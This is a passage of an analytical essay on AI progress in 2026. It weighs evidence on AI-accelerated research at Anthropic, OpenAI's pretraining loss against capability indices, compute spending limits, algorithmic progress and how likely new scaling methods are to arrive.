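METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

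Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that even METR's team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

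Outsiders have tested how much the public part of the data supports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the slope change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos existed. dprkay also notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted and labelled only as a non-AI factor.

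How much help would it take to double the pace? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out from the inputs. (Cotra works at METR but was not on this project and has not seen the redacted evidence.) Suppose that two thirds of progress comes from better methods and one third from growth in training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total requires

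1/3 + (2/3 × m) = 2

so m, the speedup in finding better methods, must be 2.5. With an even split it would have to be 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing is fixed, the speedup in methods is the square root of the speedup in labour:

m = √(labour speedup)

A value of 2.5 to 3 therefore requires researchers to work 6 to 9 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about 10 for today because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

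Under the same formula, AI help is unlikely to have caused the *start* of the break. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cited an estimate by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. The square root of 1.6 is 1.26, which would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff gave higher figures, a median of 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an average of 4 with Mythos. But Mythos was built with help from earlier models, which Todd thought were too weak to explain its gains. He found it more plausible that Anthropic was catching up or had increased training compute unusually fast. METR's later finding on compute makes faster compute growth a less likely explanation for the whole period, though a single large training run could still have produced a jump.

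nostalgebraist's explanation therefore fits late 2025 fairly well, and AI help becomes more plausible for the later part of 2026. Cotra reads METR's report in a similar way, with mixed causes at the beginning and AI the large majority now. METR's finding on total compute doesn't exclude a late expansion of RL, since Anthropic could have moved a growing share of an unchanged total into RL. METR did see how the compute was divided, and still attributed most of the current speedup to AI. That deserves some weight, but the numbers that would let anyone else test nostalgebraist's idea are among those withheld.

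In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. dprkay also guesses that the doubling is recent, and that the pace was around 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. A pace that is still rising would favour AI help as the explanation over a delayed change of method, which should produce one bend and then a straight line.

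### OpenAI's loss broke trend and the indices did not

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Neither of two capability indices, ECI and METR's own MCI, shows a corresponding break, according to a METR statement reported by Techkoll. One would expect them to bend at about the same time, because pretraining makes a model better at everything that comes later.

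The size of the missing break in the ECI trend depends on how many points a given fall in loss adds. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 and the ECI score rose by 7 points. At that ratio, the recent fall of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured would add about 14 points a year, as much as the index's entire recent growth. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by only 0.028 and the score rose by 9 points, a ratio at which the recent fall would add 50 points a year. This second ratio is surely too high, because OpenAI had nine months between those models to improve other parts of training. But even at the first ratio, the index should have risen about twice as fast if everything else had continued as before.

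A doubling in the rate of progress would probably have been visible. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by about 10 points in nine months, and at twice that rate it rises by 21. The difference is much larger than the interval around a recent score, which is roughly 3 or 4 points either way. An acceleration of 30% would add only 3 points and could easily go unnoticed. So the indices are hard to reconcile with a large break in overall capability in early 2026, but they don't rule out a small one.

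On 5 December 2026 Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested that benchmark scores can rise while loss hardly changes because models can get better at using many output tokens, for example by planning, checking a step or trying another approach. Loss reflects a different skill, which is how well a model predicts one token at a time. Models can use output tokens flexibly on ECI and MCI, so both skills raise their scores. The balance between the two skills has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

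Earlier results fit the first part of this well. OpenAI's o3 scored about 20 points above GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and Ivanov found that open-weight models improved even at a fixed perplexity. But it is still unexplained why OpenAI's gains from better use of tokens would have shrunk just as its gains from pretraining grew. The two changes would have had to be about equal in size for the total to stay on a straight line.

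That may have happened, perhaps because OpenAI's researchers shifted their effort or because long reasoning adds less when a model makes fewer mistakes without it. It would be a clear case of one scaling method flattening while another took over, but the index wouldn't show it, because it measures only their combined effect. There are other possible explanations, though. The fall on OpenAI's own code may overstate the general improvement, and the index follows the best model from any company, which was not always OpenAI's.

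METR published the idea as a research note, a format it uses for unfinished work that has had less review than its reports and may not reflect the organisation's view. METR has not yet published a test of the idea. A fairly simple one would be to give OpenAI's older and newer models the same tasks with a strict limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should follow the loss much more closely, including the bend in 2026.

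### Tests that change along with the models

ECI and the time horizon could agree about 2024 only because both measures became more sensitive to progress just as reasoning models arrived. People write benchmarks to tell current models apart, and the tests that appeared around then concentrated on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were good at. METR's suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and the best models were moving from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the same time.

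Suppose a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%. On a test of single steps, that is a gain of 0.75 units on the index's logistic scale. On a test of tasks with 20 steps, the success rate rises from 12% to 36%, a gain of 1.4 units. The same improvement therefore looks nearly twice as large on the longer tasks. Fitting a separate slope for each test is meant to correct for this, but the accuracy of the correction is limited by how much the tests overlap. An error of this kind could produce an apparent acceleration as large as the one Epoch AI found. WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, which is what we would expect if the objection were right.

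Some of the evidence does not depend on comparing different years. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within two days of each other in April 2025, and both were evaluated on the same generation of tests. The reasoning model, o3, scored 146.8, while GPT-4.1 scored 137.4. A change in the tests over time cannot explain that gap, though the gap may still exaggerate how useful reasoning is for other kinds of work. The time horizon also kept growing quickly after the best models had moved beyond the short tasks, when a one-time change in measurement should have had no further effect.

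The objection also applies to straight lines. dprkay suggests that index scores may tend to form straight lines because benchmark makers respond to progress and developers respond to benchmarks. If so, the lack of a break in 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems, and the index may account for part of the puzzle over OpenAI's loss.

Todd prefers to measure progress by revenue, which no benchmark maker controls. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined revenue growth can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. If OpenAI's revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic's grows 10-fold, their total grows about 4-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of it and nearly 7-fold when Anthropic has half. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers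 adopt existing technology, so it is a poor guide to the timing of technical progress.

### Which measures rule out a slowdown

It takes a larger distortion to make a slowdown look like a speedup than to make steady progress look like one. ECI's growth rate rose 1.9-fold in 2024, so progress could have slowed only if the index began to overstate gains by a factor of more than 1.9. For the time horizon, the factor is about 1.4. Steady progress in 2024 and 2025 is therefore quite possible, but a substantial slowdown is much less likely.

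| Measure | Trend from 2024 to 2026 | Does it rule out a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, best score | Faster from 2024, no large break since | Yes, for the tests it covers |
| METR's time horizon | Faster from 2024, still exponential in November 2026 | Yes, for checkable software tasks |
| Epoch AI's maths index | Faster with reasoning models | Yes, until early 2026 |
| AECI | Faster at Anthropic since October 2025 | Yes, for one company |
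| WeirdML V2 | Straight line | Probably, until early 2026 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Nearly flat until 2026, then steep | Silent, because it leaves out later training |
| Tasks with no automatic check | Some improvement, with few measurements | Silent |

The last row covers a large share of the work people would like AI to do. Kinniment and colleagues found that newer models were better at designing evaluations than models from a year earlier, but nobody has a series of measurements for this kind of work going back to 2023. Progress on it could therefore have slowed or sped up when the methods changed without being recorded.

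## What decides whether the next source of gains arrives in time

Test scores record what earlier methods achieved, so they can't show whether a new method will take over before gains from the current ones flatten. It is easier to study what it takes to find a new method and scale it up, which includes computing power, money, better algorithms and new ideas. Companies also increasingly use AI for the research itself.

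### How long spending on compute can keep growing

In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Anthropic's spending can't triple or quadruple every year for long. If it quadrupled each year from an annual rate of $40 billion in 2026, it would reach $640 billion in 2028 and $10 trillion in 2030, about a third of the current output of the US economy. If it tripled each year, it would reach $10 trillion only about a year later.

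Surprisingly little of the money seems to go to final training runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), an update from an AI start-up, prices a run with about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute at $0.5 million. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used, would cost about $300 million, or 3% of what Anthropic spent in one quarter. The rest presumably pays for serving customers and research experiments. If budgets stopped growing, a company could still make its training runs bigger for a while, but only by taking computing from its customers or experiments.

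Every five years, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field. The 2026 panel thinks scaling is already close to its limits. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that new, high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel also writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", which matters because investors are paying for data centres well before the returns arrive. Local opposition may slow construction too. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

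The panel's point about data fits poorly with 2026, when pretraining improved quickly at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its point about cost is stronger. But AI100 expects the next phase to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so it is predicting that new sources of gains will replace the old one, not that progress will slow overall.

### What a computing slowdown would do to progress

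Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, divide the growth in AI's inputs into three factors. Better hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year. Investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying these gives

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

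They round this down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which is raw computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If investment stopped growing, the other two factors would still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year.

That assumes algorithms keep improving at the same pace when computing grows more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the opposite. In their model, METR's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor, and the algorithmic factor improves only through experiments, which also need compute. They derive

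growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much experimental compute helps research, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. All three are constants, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The two assumptions lead to quite different slowdowns. The table below shows what would happen if investment stopped growing while hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year. It starts from the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November 2026 update and assumes that the horizon's growth rate follows that of effective compute.

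| Algorithmic progress after investment stops growing | Pace compared with before | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at sixfold a year | 71% | 5.1 months |
| Stays at threefold a year | 62% | 5.8 months |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 31% | 12 months |

In the last row, growth would be slower than at any time since 2019, when METR's data begin, but the horizon would still double every year.

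Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which compute keeps growing at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period.

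To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of the open-weight models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since models in one family share nearly the same algorithms. The log of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the log of training compute, as the theory requires, although the line bent down somewhat at the top. Adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute removed part of the bend. They consider the results consistent with the theory but not decisive.

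Progress since then has fit the model less well. In the original data for OpenAI, the horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate. By late 2026, the horizon was growing tenfold a year. If OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, its compute grows only 4.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon is therefore growing about 1.5 times as fast as compute. The model treats the ratio of these growth rates as constant, but it has changed, presumably because RL and longer reasoning made better use of the same computing.

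The forecast dates also look too late. A horizon of about 40 hours is two doublings short of a working month. At the current rate, the horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins, so the delay would affect only much longer tasks.

Algorithms could keep improving quickly after compute slows if researchers' labour matters as well as compute and AI supplies more and more of that labour. Whitfill and colleagues also exclude this possibility by assumption, and they say their model holds only until such a process takes over.

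### Whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute

Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain from better algorithms, about twice the rate in earlier studies of image and language models. At either rate, algorithms matter roughly as much as compute. If the compute used in training runs grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for 44% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute at the lower rate and 56% at the higher one.

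Kaplan goes further, writing in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. That is plausible for a company whose training runs grow slowly. If Anthropic's runs grew only 1.5-fold a year while its algorithms improved sixfold, algorithms would account for 82% of the growth. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish makes a similar but weaker claim, that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, not compute alone.

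Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models used under 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) says this total includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post notes that the strongest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. If they did, compute may have contributed more to the frontier than the figure suggests.

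Even if Kaplan is right, algorithmic progress still depends on compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If we count only the compute used in the final training run, we attribute the whole gain to algorithms, although the company may have used far more compute to find the improvement than to apply it.

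A second kind of dependence comes from algorithms whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. At 2023 levels of compute, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was the better balance between model size and amount of training text that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2022. If the total gain was 10,000-fold, those two changes would account for a factor of about 3,300 and everything else combined for a factor of three.

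This evidence suggests that if compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would slow too, because existing algorithms would stop gaining from larger scale. It also suggests that most of the progress came from rare jumps, which are harder to count on than steady, small improvements. Genewein and colleagues instead describe the history as many incremental changes that add up. The 88% figure depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline and on extrapolating small experiments to large runs, so it may exaggerate the role of the two big changes.

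Davidson accepts that many algorithms depend on scale but thinks this causes only a small error in estimates of recent progress. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, so the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

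In this example, about three quarters of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) would have happened without any growth in compute. The correction is small because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements, compared with about ten-million-fold over the ten years that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, in which case compute would grow even less between measurements than in his example. He asks them to publish the data needed to check.

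Magic's results also suggest that large efficiency gains don't require enormous training runs. Magic matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. It then scaled the same recipe up tenfold, for around $4 million, and beat every publicly available open-weight base model on perplexity. The results cover only pretraining, and a small company can build on ideas that others paid to discover. But they are strong evidence that algorithms were still improving at a fixed scale.

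### Whether AI research is running out of ideas

Larger budgets won't produce the next source of gains if nobody has an idea worth scaling. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) argues that AI's successes use up the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough would have to come from.

One study analysed 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year, which is 0 if all keywords get equal attention and approaches 1 if a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55%. When researchers switched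 between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% of the moves were into AI.

To follow ideas over time, Lu and colleagues treated each noun as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. They counted an idea as dead after three years without meeting that standard. They then fitted a logistic curve, with a decline added at the end, to the number of living ideas in each period.

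The result is a series of stacked S-curves in the number of ideas. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current era, raised the ceiling on how many ideas the field could support, and the transformer raised it again. After each rise, the number of active ideas fell below the ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Since the large language models of 2022, the number has begun to bend down before reaching the new ceiling, though Lu and colleagues warn that this period is too short for a firm conclusion. They see the same cycle after breakthroughs in structural biology.

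If they are right, they undermine Alexander's claim that unused alternatives accumulate and are ready when companies need them. When researchers all move to the winning method, they stop developing the others, so there may be fewer alternatives available. A new idea may also have more trouble getting noticed. In 73,089 peer reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

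None of this shows that models are improving more slowly, because the study measures the words in papers and has no data on what models can do. By its measure, research has been narrowest since 2024, and those years are among the fastest for both the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient while a method can still produce large gains, but their claim is about what remains for a successor.

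Counting new nouns is also an uncertain way to count new ideas, because it includes old ideas that have been renamed and misses new uses of existing words such as "reasoning". Much of the important work in 2026 happened inside companies that don't publish it. The papers come from a database snapshot taken in December 2025, and if the newest ones were missing, the number of ideas would seem to fall at the end of the period.

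So far, new sources of gains have not taken longer to arrive. The transformer came five years after AlexNet, and large language models about five years after that, but reasoning models followed only two years later. Reasoning models relied on reinforcement learning, which was already decades old, so a new method can draw on much older ideas. If the stock of ideas is shrinking, the effect could therefore take many years to appear.

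### AI as a source of new methods

AI systems that do research might make up for a shortage of ideas or people. But in October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed the higher score to more compute and organisational investment.

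About 88% of code changes at the company still needed a person to steer or contribute. If the other 12% took no time and AI gave no help with the rest, then by Amdahl's law the work would be only 1.14 times as fast. The real gain in coding is surely larger, because someone who steers an AI for ten minutes may save a day of work. But if progress is limited by choosing experiments or waiting for their results, even a large gain in coding may do little to speed it up.

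A few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two accounts may be compatible. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could help a great deal and still leave the pace unchanged. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by adding researchers, and each doubling came to require over 18 times as many. A steady trend at Google could therefore hide a growing research effort, part of it now supplied by AI.

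In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that progress in AI gets harder, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

A simple way to picture such a loop is to suppose that each unit of progress leads to g further units, because better AI speeds up research. Total progress is then

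1 / (1 − g)

times what it would have been without the loop. The loop sustains itself when g reaches 1, so Naam's estimate corresponds to a g of about 0.1 to 0.2, which adds only 11% to 25%. Doubling the pace takes a g of 0.5. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly through AI, would imply a stronger loop than Naam's, but one still well short of 1.

Naam published his estimate in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and says that he could be wrong and that better data are badly needed. He is sceptical about an explosion but still expects AI to progress incredibly rapidly compared with nearly any other technology, so his argument gives little support to the view that AI progress is about to slow.

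Anthropic's experience may reflect compute as well as AI help. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour of a research team, progress speeds up 1.46-fold. The team then has more ideas to test, which gives the company good reason to double its research compute too, and with both doubled, progress speeds up twofold. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this added compute cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to below half. If so, AI researchers need a growing supply of compute to keep speeding up progress, and a spending slowdown would limit them as well.

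Larsen and Dean (2026) rely on the same link in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, where they propose slowing AI down on purpose by capping the share of a company's compute that goes to research on new capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The next source of gains could therefore arrive late because governments or companies chose to delay it.

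McCandlish, by contrast, thinks progress may keep accelerating as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. Pachocki thinks another burst of advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. According to overfeed.news, he also expects further transformative capabilities once the loss on OpenAI's test falls to around 0.68 to 0.70.

OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November. Its successors would reach that range within two and a half to four months at the rate of improvement since February 2026, but would need about a year and a half to nearly two and a half years at the rate from 2022 to early 2026. The loss that OpenAI's models have in mid-2027 will therefore be a fairly good test of whether the pretraining gains of 2026 were a one-time catch-up. Pachocki hedged his forecast with "conceivably," though, and he leads the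 research he is forecasting.

### What a few past successions can support

Toby Ord expects scaling to matter less from now on, perhaps about half as much as before. In an online discussion in 2026, he predicted a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. He still saw room for two more tenfold increases in RL compute. He thought time horizons might keep rising in 2026 because companies were spending more on inference, so steady growth that year would be weak evidence of a new S-curve.

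According to Ord, the outlook would change if a scaling idea revived pretraining, RL or inference, or gave developers something new to scale. OpenAI's renewed pretraining progress looks like such a revival, especially since Anthropic's loss also kept falling with fairly small training runs. Ord may disagree, because he has doubts about how OpenAI measured its loss. His forecast is mainly about 2027 and later, so the results of 2026 can't refute it.

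The simplest way to turn past successions into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. If a successor has arrived in time in all n past cases, the rule gives the chance that the next one will as

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If a new source of gains arrived in time in every past case, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will too at 80% for three cases and 83% for four. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, and that the cases are independent. If RL, longer reasoning and agents are really one development, they count as one case and the chance falls to 67%.

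Three successes in a row would happen one time in twenty even if the success rate were only 37%, so the usual statistical standard doesn't rule out a rate that low. People also decided what counted as a new method after seeing what had worked, as Kurzweil did with his five computing technologies.

Timing is harder still. Suppose new methods arrive at random, at an unknown average rate, and n have arrived in the past T years. With no other information about the rate, the chance that none arrives in the next s years is

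(T / (T + s))^n

With three arrivals in six years, there is a 42% chance that no new method arrives in the next two. If the three count as a single arrival, the chance is 75%, and the formula matches Alexander's version of Lindy's law. So a long gap is possible even after several new methods have arrived.

A long gap between new methods need not mean a slowdown, because an existing method can keep improving or start improving again. A possible example is what Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls compute extrapolation: some recent models keep improving when they get more inference compute on a task than they ever used on one during training. Tillman expects better memory management and teams of agents to extend this. If a model trained on day-long tasks can make good use of a month of computing, developers don't have to pay for month-long training tasks. It is unclear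 whether this would count as a new method or as a higher ceiling for inference compute, so even the number of past successions depends on how methods are defined.

For these reasons, the record gives better grounds for rejecting confident pessimism than for making a forecast. Growth in inputs is a stronger argument because it explains why new methods would arrive, but most of those inputs depend on the growth of compute, which must slow within a few years.

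According to Genewein and colleagues, the pace of the past decade might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, or the current paradigm might reach its natural limits by then. They also warn that an average forecast may be of little use to decision-makers because uncertainty grows so quickly under exponential growth. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will be 1,000 times larger in three years, but it will be 125 times larger with fivefold growth and 8,000 times larger with twentyfold growth.

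Forecasts of capability have the same problem. Ho and colleagues extended their index to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast assumes the old trend continues, and they caution that it leaves out what drives the trend. A change of method could alter how much capability each unit of compute produces, and a curve fitted to the old method wouldn't capture that change.
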